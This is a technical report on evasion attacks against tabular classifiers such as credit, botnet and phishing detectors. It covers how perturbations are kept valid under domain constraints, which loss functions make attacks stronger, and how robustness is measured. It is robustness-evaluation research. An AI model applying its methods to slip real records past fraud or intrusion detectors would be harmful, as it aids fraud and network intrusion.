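# Evasion attacks under validity constraints: the objective, the constraint grammar and the difficulty of optimising

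## Background: classifiers, small changes and records that cannot exist

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. The numbers are features, measured properties of the thing being labelled, such as the pixel intensities of a photograph, the amount and term of a loan, or the count of dots in a web address. A classifier h takes a feature vector x with d entries and computes C scores, one per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, argmax_c h_c(x). Neural networks usually end in a softmax, which rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the label depends on whether that score reaches a threshold.

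An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x whose correct label is y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ any label other than y, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label; with only two classes, there is no difference. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made an image classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer can see.

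### Measuring the size of a change

"Tiny" needs a measure, and the usual ones are the L_p norms. For a vector v with n entries and p of at least 1, the L_p norm is

(|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p).

The perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 0) changes two features out of four. Its L_1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7. Its L_2 norm is its straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its L_∞ norm, the limit of the L_p norm as p grows, is the largest absolute change, 4. The L_0 measure counts the nonzero entries, here 2. An L_p ball with budget ε contains every perturbation whose L_p norm is at most ε. With ε = 5, δ lies inside the L_∞ ball, on the edge of the L_2 ball and outside the L_1 ball.

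L_0, the number of non-zero entries in δ, is called a norm but is not one, because doubling a non-zero δ leaves the count unchanged instead of doubling it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) instead attributes this to a failure of the triangle inequality. That seems to be a mistake, since the sum of two vectors cannot have more non-zero entries than the two vectors have in total.

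A distance budget such as 0.5 also means little unless the reader knows the dataset and how its features are scaled. In raw units, a change of 500 dollars in a loan amount outweighs any change in an interest rate, so researchers rescale the features first. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible L_2 distance is then the square root of the number of features, about 6.9 for their credit data and 27.5 for their network data. They allowed the attacker a distance of 0.2 on the credit data and 4 on the network data.

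### Why a size limit seemed enough for images

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains that, in image classification, a small enough L_p perturbation leaves a picture that people would still put in the same class and that is still meaningful, not noise. Maxime Cordy made the second point in an interview for TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications*, saying that "any reasonably small perturbation of an image yields a valid image". The only remaining hard constraint is that pixel values stay in their range, which clipping enforces.

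Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they declined to say which is best. An imperfect metric did little harm for images, because an image slightly too far from the original is still a valid image.

The standard attack grew up around this convenient set. It starts from a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low score. The gradient of the loss with respect to x lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases, and gradient ascent takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD; the "descent" is on the negative of the loss) adds one operation: after each step it moves the point back to the nearest point of the ball. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for the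 L_∞ ball, one step reads

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ loss(x^t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. For an L_∞ ball, Π simply clips each entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. For an L_2 ball it shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than that.

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, so PGD might easily get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at different points but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The results are decent evidence for this conjecture on handwritten digits and small photographs inside a plain L_∞ ball, but not for allowed sets of other shapes.

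### A loan that does not add up

Consider a loan with amount L, monthly interest rate R, a term of T months and a fixed monthly instalment I. The instalment is not a free choice. The T payments, each discounted back to the day of the loan at rate R, must be worth L:

L = I/(1+R) + I/(1+R)^2 + … + I/(1+R)^T.

Summing the series and solving for I gives

I = L·R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1).

With L = 10,000, R = 0.01 and T = 36, the instalment I is about 332.14. Raising L alone to 10,500 changes one feature by 5%. The instalment should then be about 348.75, but the record still has 332.14. A borrower who paid 332.14 each month would still owe about 715 at the end of the term. No lender could produce this record, and anyone with the formula can reject it before the classifier scores it.

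PGD can violate this constraint in its first step. Its sign step moves each feature with a non-zero gradient by α, up or down according to that feature's own gradient. If the classifier's score improves with a larger loan and with a smaller instalment, PGD raises L and lowers I in the same step, which is the opposite of what the formula requires. Projecting onto the ball does not correct this, because the projection limits how far the features move without enforcing any relation between them.

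In two experiments, attacks that ignored the constraints produced few or no valid records. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD against neural networks for credit and for botnet detection. It changed the label of 22.2% of the loans and all the botnet records, but none of the resulting records was valid. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, found a similar result with a newer attack on loan data. When they ran it without constraints and discarded the invalid results afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid records with a changed label remained. When they instead recomputed the instalment after every step and froze the features a borrower cannot change, the count was 2,832.3 under the same size budget. The low first figure came from how they ran the attack, so it is not evidence that the model is robust.

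Small changes can break categories as well as arithmetic. Datasets often store a category as a one-hot encoding, a group of columns with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A gradient step turns these values into fractions, as in Zeng and colleagues' example of a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), which uses network intrusion detection as its test case, lists three ways such a group can be invalid: a value other than 0 or 1, two columns set to 1, or no column set to 1.

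The ball is also meant to keep the correct label the same, but it does not ensure this for records, even with validity constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, so L_0 = 1, and the new record is valid. But the applicant is now a worse risk, so a classifier that switches to "reject" has probably made no mistake.

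### Feature space and problem space

A vector is valid if some real object could have produced it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this with a feature mapping φ, which takes a real object z and returns its feature vector x = φ(z). The objects (loans, programs, web pages, traffic) make up the problem space Z, and the vectors that the classifier reads make up the feature space.

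For images, φ is essentially the identity, because the pixels are the features. For most other data, someone designed φ. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, describe features computed by applying operators such as minimum, maximum, average and total to raw records. These operators create their own dependencies between features. For example, the average cannot exceed the maximum, whatever the traffic. They also give an example with four features that must sum to 1. The point (0.2, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34) is feasible, but (0.5, 0.13, 0.33, 0.4) sums to 1.36 and corresponds to no raw data.

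Going from a vector back to an object is the hard part. Pierazzi and colleagues call this by its established name, the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many web addresses have the same length and number of dots, so a vector of those features does not identify a single address. Other vectors match no object at all. For example, no 30-character address can contain a 40-character hostname. In domains such as software, φ is also usually not differentiable, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient back through it to the object.

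This leaves two ways to attack. One is to alter real objects, which gives valid results by construction but needs a new set of allowed alterations for every domain. The other is to alter the vector directly and require the result to satisfy a set of formulas Ω that describe valid vectors, written x + δ ⊨ Ω. The second takes less effort and carries over from loans to network traffic without redesign, but it depends on Ω being complete. Every vector that comes from a real object satisfies a correct Ω, but if Ω is incomplete, a vector can satisfy it and still correspond to no possible object.

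### What the attacker knows and controls

This report uses the threat model that Simonetto and colleagues stated in 2021. The attacker knows the classifier and its parameters, the features, and Ω. It can change only some of the features, called mutable. The system accepts a record only if it satisfies Ω.

Whether a feature is mutable depends on who supplies its value. Zeng and colleagues assume that a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit credit-bureau records or the platform's internal fields.

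A white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, is a worst case. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that real attackers more often see only a model's inputs and outputs. Carlini and Wagner also assume full knowledge, and the usual defence of this assumption is that an outsider can train a substitute model, attack it, and carry the result over to the original. It is easier to assume that the attacker knows Ω for some rules than for others. An attacker can find the instalment formula in any finance textbook, but not a bank's internal consistency checks.

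### Four recurring datasets

Most experiments on this problem use the same few datasets. Simonetto and colleagues reported the sizes shown in the table in 2024. They attacked only records that the model already labelled correctly and that belong to the critical class, which is the one an attacker would want to escape.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Critical class | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
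| LCLD | 1,220,092 | 28 (47 after one-hot encoding) | loans not repaid | 20% |
| CTU-13 | 198,128 | 756 | botnet traffic | 0.7% |
| URL | 11,430 | 63 | phishing addresses | 50% |
| WiDS | 91,713 | 186 | patients who died | 8.6% |

LCLD comes from the public loan files of Lending Club, an American online lender. The raw files have 151 features. Simonetto and colleagues dropped loans whose outcome was still open, features that were mostly missing, and features that nobody could know at the time of the request, because these would reveal the outcome. Lending Club had accepted every loan in the file, and the label records whether the borrower repaid, although papers sometimes call the critical class "rejected" loans. Repayment is hard to predict. The 2021 neural network reached an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that it scored a random bad loan above a random good one 72% of the time, where guessing gives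 50%. Zeng and colleagues prepared the same source differently and got 188 columns, so their counts do not match the others.

CTU-13 holds traffic from a Czech university campus mixed with traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Chernikova and Oprea used the three of its 13 scenarios that involve a botnet named Neris. They produced the 756 features by summing packets, bytes and connection durations for each port on a list of common ports. The attacker here can add connections but not remove them. Detection is nearly perfect on clean data (an AUROC above 0.99), but botnet records are so rare that the 2021 attacks had only 389 test records to start from.

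Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020) built the URL dataset in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*. They took legitimate addresses from the Alexa and Yandex listings and phishing addresses from two public blocklists, PhishTank and OpenPhish. They then removed duplicates and dead links and kept at most 12 addresses per domain. Their 87 features describe the text of the address, the content of the page, and what outside services report about the domain; the attack papers use 63 of them.

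The WiDS dataset, from a 2020 Women in Data Science competition, contains medical measurements of patients admitted to intensive care, and the task is to predict who survives. It is hard to see who would gain from making a dying patient look like a likely survivor, so an attack on this dataset is better understood as a stress test of the model than as a realistic threat.

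## The untargeted objective and its equivalent forms

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues stated the attack as a search for one vector. Given a record x with correct label y, find a perturbation δ in the set

Δ_p(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω}

such that

argmax_c h_c(x + δ) ≠ y.

The set, read "delta p of x", contains every perturbation that lies in the L_p ball and produces a record that satisfies all the formulas in Ω. The last line means that the predicted class of the changed record is not y.

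The earlier loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. With the features in the order amount, rate, term, instalment, the perturbation (500, 0, 0, 0) raises the amount but not the instalment. This breaks the instalment formula, so the perturbation lies outside Δ_p(x) however large ε is. The perturbation (500, 0, 0, 16.61) also raises the instalment by the amount the formula requires, so it belongs to Δ_p(x) if its norm, after rescaling, is at most ε.

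Because of Ω, the allowed perturbations differ from record to record. Adding 16.61 to the instalment is valid for this loan but not for one with a different interest rate. The set always contains δ = 0, since x came from a real object and is already valid. Any δ in the set that changes the label meets the objective, regardless of the classifier's confidence in the new label, so there is nothing to maximise.

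### One untargeted attack as C − 1 targeted ones

A targeted attack replaces "≠ y" with "= t" for one chosen wrong class t. Every successful untargeted perturbation produces one of the C − 1 wrong labels, so the set of successful perturbations is the union of the sets that succeed for each target. An attacker who could solve all C − 1 targeted problems exactly would therefore also solve the untargeted one, and if none of them has a solution, no attack exists.

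Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, put this in a form that an optimiser can use. For each wrong class j, the optimiser finds the perturbation δ that maximises the margin h_j(x + δ) − h_y(x + δ), then keeps the largest of the C − 1 results. If that margin is positive, its perturbation is a successful attack. If it is zero or negative, no successful attack exists (leaving ties aside). A positive margin for class j does not mean that the model predicts j, because a third class may score higher, but the input is misclassified either way. The paper states the result for a norm ball, but the argument does not depend on the ball's shape, so it also holds for Δ_p(x).

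Splitting the problem by wrong class also helps when an optimiser gets stuck. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature, three classes and a linear classifier. Only one of the two wrong classes can outscore the correct one, and only at the left end of the allowed interval. The other gets closer to the correct class's score towards the right end but never exceeds it. PGD that maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct one moves left or right depending on where it starts, so two random starts succeed 75% of the time. One run per wrong class always succeeds. Across a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the possible attacks, and 92.39% where only one wrong class was reachable.

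Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per class finds the best attack if the classifier is linear and the allowed set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Validity constraints can make the set non-convex. For example, the point halfway between two valid loans with different terms generally has the wrong instalment. Splitting the attack by class makes no difference on the four recurring datasets, because each has two classes and C − 1 is 1.

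### Maximising a loss, minimising a norm, bounding a cost

Optimisers need something to increase or decrease, so researchers rewrite the objective. The most common version, which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call the max-loss form, keeps the budget fixed and maximises a loss:

maximise loss(h(x + δ), y) over δ in Δ_p(x).

PGD solves this approximately when the set is a plain ball. For each record, the attack either succeeds or fails at a given ε, and the results over a test set give a robust accuracy at that ε.

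The min-norm form drops the budget and looks for the smallest change that works. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write it for two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a classifier that outputs a single number f(x), whose sign is the prediction:

minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y·f(x + δ) < 0.

Here the inequalities g(x) ≤ b serve as Ω. The product y·f(x) is positive when the predicted sign matches the label, so the last condition requires a wrong prediction. Squaring and halving the norm does not change which δ is smallest, but it simplifies the derivative.

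Because the inequality is strict, there is usually no smallest change that succeeds. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary leaves f at exactly 0, where the prediction is not yet wrong, and for any change that ends just past the boundary, a slightly smaller one also works. Nishad and colleagues therefore replace the 0 with a small negative threshold, about −0.0001, and solve the problem with multipliers and penalties. The solution gives each record a distance, which Liang and colleagues call its robustness radius.

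The third version replaces the norm with any cost that someone can compute. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2024), in *CaFA*, look for a δ such that

M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ ⊨ T and Cost(δ) ≤ B,

where M is the classifier, T is a set of constraints that they mine from data, and B is the budget. In principle the cost could be money. Their own cost has two parts: the largest change in any numerical feature as a fraction of that feature's range, and the number of features changed. In practice they treat the parts differently. They cap the largest change at 1/30 of the range and then reduce the number of changed features, by repeatedly freezing the feature that contributes least and running the attack again. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, reuse this objective to test kernel machines, classifiers that score an input by its similarity to training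 examples. They write ε for B and try caps of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075.

The three forms agree when they use the same constraints and measure of size, and the optimiser solves them exactly. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest valid change that makes the classifier wrong. A successful attack within ε exists exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. In the max-loss form, the equivalent condition is that the largest achievable margin is positive. If Cost(δ) = ‖δ‖_p and B = ε, the cost-bounded form is identical to the original objective.

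A record's radius tells us more than whether an attack succeeds at one budget. Suppose four records have radii 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 2. Robust accuracy is then 75% at ε = 0.2, 50% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1, and the radii give its value at every other ε too. Liang and colleagues argue for reporting radii for this reason, and say that robust accuracy at one preset ε is often a bad measure.

The max-loss form can also produce radii. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an evaluator can find the radius by bisecting between a budget at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds. Yadav and colleagues did this for 388 images of clothing that all their models classified correctly, which allowed a comparison image by image that average accuracy at a single ε would not. The median image needed a larger change to fool a kernel machine trained in the ordinary way than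 to fool a neural network trained on attacked images.

This equivalence no longer holds when a perturbation's size is measured by two quantities, such as how many features change and how far they move, because there may be no single smallest perturbation. One may move two features a long way while another moves ten features slightly. Neither is smaller until someone decides how to trade off the two quantities.

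Real optimisers are also inexact, and in both forms their errors make the model look more robust than it is. The max-loss form overestimates robust accuracy when the optimiser misses an attack, and the min-norm form overestimates the radius when the optimiser finds an attack that is larger than necessary.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Nearly all of these attacks need a substitute for "the label is wrong", which jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy rises as p_y falls, but with three or more classes it can rank two candidates in the wrong order.

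Let the correct class be the first of three, and suppose an attack can reach either of these outputs.

| Output | Cross-entropy | Best wrong class minus correct class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | −0.10 | correct |
| (0.45, 0.46, 0.09) | 0.80 | +0.01 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and fails, even though a successful attack was available. The margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one, is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so it ranks the successful attack above the failed one. Researchers usually compute it on the scores before the softmax, which changes its size but not its sign.

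With C classes, the model predicts the correct class whenever that class's probability, p_y, is above 1/2, and a wrong class whenever p_y is below 1/C. Between these values, p_y alone does not determine the prediction. For three classes, this range corresponds to a cross-entropy between ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and both rows of the table fall in it. The range widens with the number of classes. Robey and colleagues compare a correctly classified input whose probability is spread almost evenly over all classes with a misclassified input whose probability is split almost evenly between the correct class and one other. With 100 classes, the cross-entropy is about 4.6 for the correctly classified input and about 0.7 for the misclassified one.

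They trace the problem to using cross-entropy, a training loss, as the attack objective. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimising it during training also pushes the error down. An attacker maximises it instead, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error.

To extend their evolutionary search attack, MoEvA2, to more than two classes, Simonetto and colleagues (2021) propose minimising h_y(x), the probability of the correct class. This ranks candidates exactly as cross-entropy does, so it would also prefer (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). They ran their experiments only on two-class data, where this flaw cannot arise.

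Experiments on images support the margin loss, but less clearly than the theory suggests. Robey and colleagues' attack, which maximises each margin separately, matched AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy did better on some models. It concludes that no single loss is reliable enough, and that switching between losses during a run gives a stronger attack than either loss alone.

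The results of Liang and colleagues contradict the theory in one respect, since cross-entropy should suffer most when there are many classes. With a PGD variant and an L_∞ budget, the margin loss was stronger on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where it left 67.71% robust accuracy against 69.44% for cross-entropy. On 100 classes of larger photographs, cross-entropy was stronger, leaving 46.78% against 47.54% for the margin loss. This is probably because Robey and colleagues' example concerns the best point of each loss, while a real attack stops wherever its gradient ascent ends, and cross-entropy may sometimes give it a better path. In both cases, combining the successes of the two losses did better than either alone.

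The choice of loss mattered much more when Liang and colleagues attacked with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy from 90.81% to 88.71% with cross-entropy and to 68.20% with the margin loss. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have made a fairly fragile model look robust.

For two classes, the ranking problem disappears. Let m be the wrong score minus the correct score, before the softmax. Cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e^m), which rises whenever m rises, so both losses rank candidates in the same order. The cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of m multiplied by 1 − p_y, so it points the same way but is shorter. For a record that the model classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence, it is a thousand times shorter. Plain PGD with sign steps ignores this length, but the length matters once an attack adds a penalty for broken constraints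 to the loss, because the relative lengths of the loss and penalty gradients then affect whether a step goes towards a wrong label or towards validity.

The loss can also dominate the constraints. Liang and colleagues found that their solver could keep raising an unbounded loss while making little progress towards satisfying the constraints. They capped the margin loss at 0.01, since any value above zero is a success, and cross-entropy at ln C, above which the predicted label must be wrong. In their example, the solver with capped losses reached a solution that satisfied the constraints within a few iterations.

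### The success test and its three checks

An evaluator can test an attack's output directly against the objective, whatever function the attack maximised. The changed record must be valid, the classifier must mislabel it, and the perturbation must be no larger than ε. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues wrote these conditions for a record of the critical class as h(x + δ) < t, ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, and a total constraint violation of exactly 0, where t is the score at which the model flags a record. In practice, an equality such as the instalment formula needs a small tolerance, if only because lenders round to the cent.

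A single record must pass all three checks, so separate pass rates can mislead badly, as the 2021 results on loans show. C-PGD, a gradient attack that penalises broken constraints, found records that were valid and within budget for 61.68% of the loans and misclassified records for 22.03%, but records that passed all three checks for only 9.85%. MoEvA2, which keeps a population of candidates for each loan, found a valid candidate for every loan and a misclassified one for 99.90%, but a candidate that was both for only 97.48%. For about 2.4% of the loans, then, it found both valid and misclassified candidates, but no candidate that was both.

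Some success measures set no limit on a record's distance from the original. Nishad and colleagues count a success whenever the record is valid and mislabelled. This suits a method that minimises the distance, but the resulting rate is not comparable with one at a fixed ε. Ben-Tov and colleagues' feasible success rate is the share of test records that end up both mislabelled and consistent with the mined constraints, however large the change. They report the size of the changes separately, which is necessary because it differs widely between the attacks they compare.

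In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) check the label and the budget but not validity. They attack intrusion detectors, including models that classify new rows from labelled examples supplied at prediction time. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the model and do not claim that every altered row could be real traffic. They also measure how often random noise of the same maximum size succeeds, and subtract that rate from the attack's success rate. The attack did better than noise in most settings. This control would be useful with validity constraints too, because a model that fails under random valid changes is fragile even without a clever attacker.

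AURORA, the evaluation tool of Silva and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no validity check with a weight based on distance. Results get full weight up to a threshold computed from the dataset. Beyond it, the weight falls to a tenth at twice the threshold and keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Broken one-hot groups add to the distance but, as Silva and colleagues describe the rule, only once the distance is over the threshold, so a small invalid change would keep its full weight. That is hard to defend for records that a system would reject immediately. The 2021 PGD attack on loans, which produced mislabelled records but no valid ones, would score above zero under this weighting, though it scores zero on the three-part test.

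### From single results to rates

Robust accuracy is the share of tested inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Of n tested inputs, let m be wrong from the start and let s be those for which the attack passes all three checks. Then

robust accuracy = (n − m − s) / n.

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues left the m inputs that the model already misclassified unperturbed and counted them as errors. They counted an input as correctly classified when the attack returned an invalid record. If s of the n inputs are attacked successfully, the success rate among those actually attacked is s / (n − m). The accuracy of one of their loan models, a TabTransformer, fell from 69.5% to 27.1% under CAPGD, a gradient attack with an adaptive step size. This is a drop of 42.4 points, but a success rate of 61% on the loans that the model had classified correctly. One paper's "61% success"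 and another's "27% robust accuracy" may therefore describe the same experiment.

Counting every test input instead credits the attack with errors the model already makes. Ben-Tov and colleagues' plain attack success rate divides the number of mislabelled outputs by the size of the whole test set. Their network for bank marketing data has a clean accuracy of 89.0%, so by the formula as written, an attack that changed nothing would score 11%.

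When an attack alters only the critical class, robust accuracy is the share of bad loans, botnet records or phishing addresses that the model still catches under attack. A model that flags every record would reach 100% and be useless, so the false-alarm rate should be reported as well. Accuracy on the critical class is also easy to mistake for accuracy on all records. Simonetto and colleagues list clean accuracies of 95% to 98% for botnet detection, which almost certainly cover the botnet records alone. Only 0.7% of the records in the full data are botnet traffic, so a model that never raised an alarm would score higher there, at 99.3%.

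### Wrong compared with what

In Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 objective, the attack must change the model's original prediction, so that H(x + δ) ≠ H(x). In their 2024 version, the model must predict a label other than y. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls the first definition "prediction change" and the second "corrupted instance".

The two forms conflict on inputs that the model already gets wrong. Suppose the model approves a bad loan. If the prediction only has to differ from y, the attack has succeeded before it starts, but if it has to differ from H(x), the attack succeeds only by getting the loan refused, which corrects the model's mistake. Nassiri and colleagues avoid this conflict by counting changed predictions only on rows that the model classified correctly before the attack, where H(x) and y are the same.

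Comparing with H(x) has the practical advantage of needing no true labels. Silva and colleagues offer both an adversarial accuracy, which requires labels, and a misclassification rate, which only compares predictions before and after the attack. The misclassification rate can be used to monitor a deployed model whose outcomes are not yet known, such as one that predicts whether this year's borrowers will repay. Despite its name, it does not show whether the new prediction is wrong.

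| Measure | Invalid outputs | Compared with | Size limit in the test | Inputs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, Simonetto and colleagues, 2024 | attack fails | y | L_2 norm of 0.5 | critical class |
| Feasible success rate, Ben-Tov and colleagues | attack fails | y | none | all |
| Attack success rate, Nishad and colleagues | attack fails | y | none | one class |
| Evasion rate, Nassiri and colleagues | no check | H(x) | L_∞ norm of 0.05 to 0.50 | correct before the attack |
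| Adjusted misclassification rate, Silva and colleagues | can lower the weight | H(x) | lower weight beyond a threshold | all |

A third definition compares the new prediction with the correct label of the changed record, c(x + δ), rather than the original. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that evaluators usually cannot measure this, because nobody has labelled the changed records. All three definitions agree when the model is right about x and the change does not alter the correct label. The correct label may change for the applicant who becomes unemployed, and the other two definitions would then count a justified refusal as a successful attack. None of the measures in the table can detect such cases, so any of the rates may include changes to which the model responded correctly.

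## A grammar for validity constraints

To check that a changed record satisfies Ω, a program needs Ω in a form that it can evaluate. Simonetto and colleagues designed a small language for this in 2021, after reviewing the kinds of constraint in earlier attack papers. Its grammar takes two lines:

ω := ω_1 ∧ ω_2 | ω_1 ∨ ω_2 | ψ_1 ⪰ ψ_2 | f ∈ {ψ_1 … ψ_k}

ψ := c | f | ψ_1 ⊕ ψ_2 | x_i

The sign := means "has one of the following forms", and the vertical bars separate the forms. The letter ω stands for a formula, which is true or false of a record, and ψ stands for a numeric expression. Both letters also appear on the right-hand side, so small formulas and expressions can combine into larger ones without limit.

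### Numbers, comparisons and connectives

The simplest expressions are single numbers. A constant c is a fixed number such as 36. A feature f stands for its value in the record under test, x + δ, while x_i stands for the value of feature i in the original record, before the attack. The form ψ_1 ⊕ ψ_2 combines two expressions by arithmetic, where ⊕ is any one of +, −, × and /. (Later in the same paper, ⊕ means "exclusive or", a different operation.)

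The formula ψ_1 ⪰ ψ_2 compares two numeric expressions, where ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The formula f ∈ {ψ_1 … ψ_k} is true when the feature f equals one of the listed expressions. Two formulas joined by ∧ ("and") are true if both hold, and two joined by ∨ ("or") are true if at least one holds. A valid record satisfies every formula in Ω, so Ω is equivalent to a single formula that joins them all with ∧.

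*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example open_accounts ≤ total_accounts from credit data. Each name is a feature and therefore an expression, and ≤ joins the two into a formula. A rule such as f_1/f_2 < f_3 takes one more step, because the division first combines f_1 and f_2 into a single expression.

The membership form is only a convenience. T ∈ {36, 60} means the same as T = 36 ∨ T = 60.

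### The loan, one type of constraint at a time

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues sorted constraints into immutability, boundaries, types and relations between features, and stated that the grammar can express all of them. The earlier loan's original values are x_1 = 10,000 for the amount L, x_2 = 0.01 for the monthly rate R, x_3 = 36 for the term T and x_4 = 332.14 for the instalment I.

An immutability constraint has the form f = x_i. If the lender sets the interest rate, the constraint is R = x_2, which fixes this borrower's rate at 0.01. The formula uses x_2 rather than the number 0.01, so it works unchanged for every other loan in the dataset.

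A boundary limits a single feature, usually on both sides. If a lender offers loans of between 1,000 and 40,000 dollars, the loan amount L must satisfy L ≥ 1,000 ∧ L ≤ 40,000. For LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues set each limit at the feature's smallest or largest value in the training data.

A type constraint restricts what kind of value a feature can take. If the lender offers only three-year and five-year loans, the formula is T ∈ {36, 60}, where T is the loan term in months. A continuous feature such as a rate needs no type formula.

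Whole numbers are harder to express because the grammar has no test for them. If a count has known limits, a constraint can list the allowed values, as in f ∈ {0, 1, 2, …, 100}. If it has no upper limit, no formula can restrict it to whole numbers. Each formula contains finitely many comparisons, and each comparison switches between true and false only finitely many times as one feature rises, whereas "is a whole number" switches at every integer. In practice, attack programs tend to handle integers separately. The 2023 version by Simonetto and colleagues rounds them and uses the grammar only for relations between features.

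A one-hot group needs two conditions. Suppose that a loan's purpose is debt, a car or a home, with one column for each. The formula is

b_1 ∈ {0, 1} ∧ b_2 ∈ {0, 1} ∧ b_3 ∈ {0, 1} ∧ b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = 1.

Both the sum condition and the membership conditions are needed, because the sum alone would allow (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the membership conditions alone would allow (1, 1, 0). Together they allow only three of the eight combinations of zeros and ones, one for each purpose. Ben-Tov and colleagues enforce the same rule, that exactly one column of the group equals 1.

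A relation, such as open_accounts ≤ total_accounts, constrains two or more features jointly. The instalment formula is also a relation, but it is harder to write down.

All these formulas are in dollars and months, while attacks usually work on rescaled features. If loan amounts run from 1,000 to 40,000, an amount s on the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to L = 1,000 + 39,000·s. This conversion uses only addition and multiplication, so it can be written into any formula. It is easy to forget, and without it the formula T ∈ {36, 60} would reject every loan, because the two loan terms are 0 and 1 in the rescaled data.

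### If-then rules without a negation sign

Half of the relations for the URL dataset are rules such as "if the address contains 'http', it also contains a slash". Let a be the number of times "http" appears and b the number of slashes. The rule "if a > 0 then b > 0" fails only when a is positive and b is not. Every other address satisfies

a ≤ 0 ∨ b > 0.

An address without "http" passes because of the left half, whatever its slashes, and one with "http" has to pass by the right half.

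"If ω_1 then ω_2" means "not ω_1, or ω_2". The grammar has no sign for "not", but it doesn't need one because it includes the opposite of every comparison. The opposite of < is ≥, of > is ≤, and of = is ≠. Negating a longer formula means negating each part and swapping ∧ with ∨, so "not (a > 0 ∧ b = 0)" becomes a ≤ 0 ∨ b ≠ 0. Similarly, "f is not in {1, 2}" becomes f ≠ 1 ∧ f ≠ 2. Repeating these steps moves every "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison, which is then replaced by its opposite.

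Disjunctions also make up for some missing functions. The grammar has no maximum, but the formula

(f_1 ≥ f_2 ∧ m = f_1) ∨ (f_1 < f_2 ∧ m = f_2)

states that m is the larger of f_1 and f_2. Minimums and absolute values work the same way.

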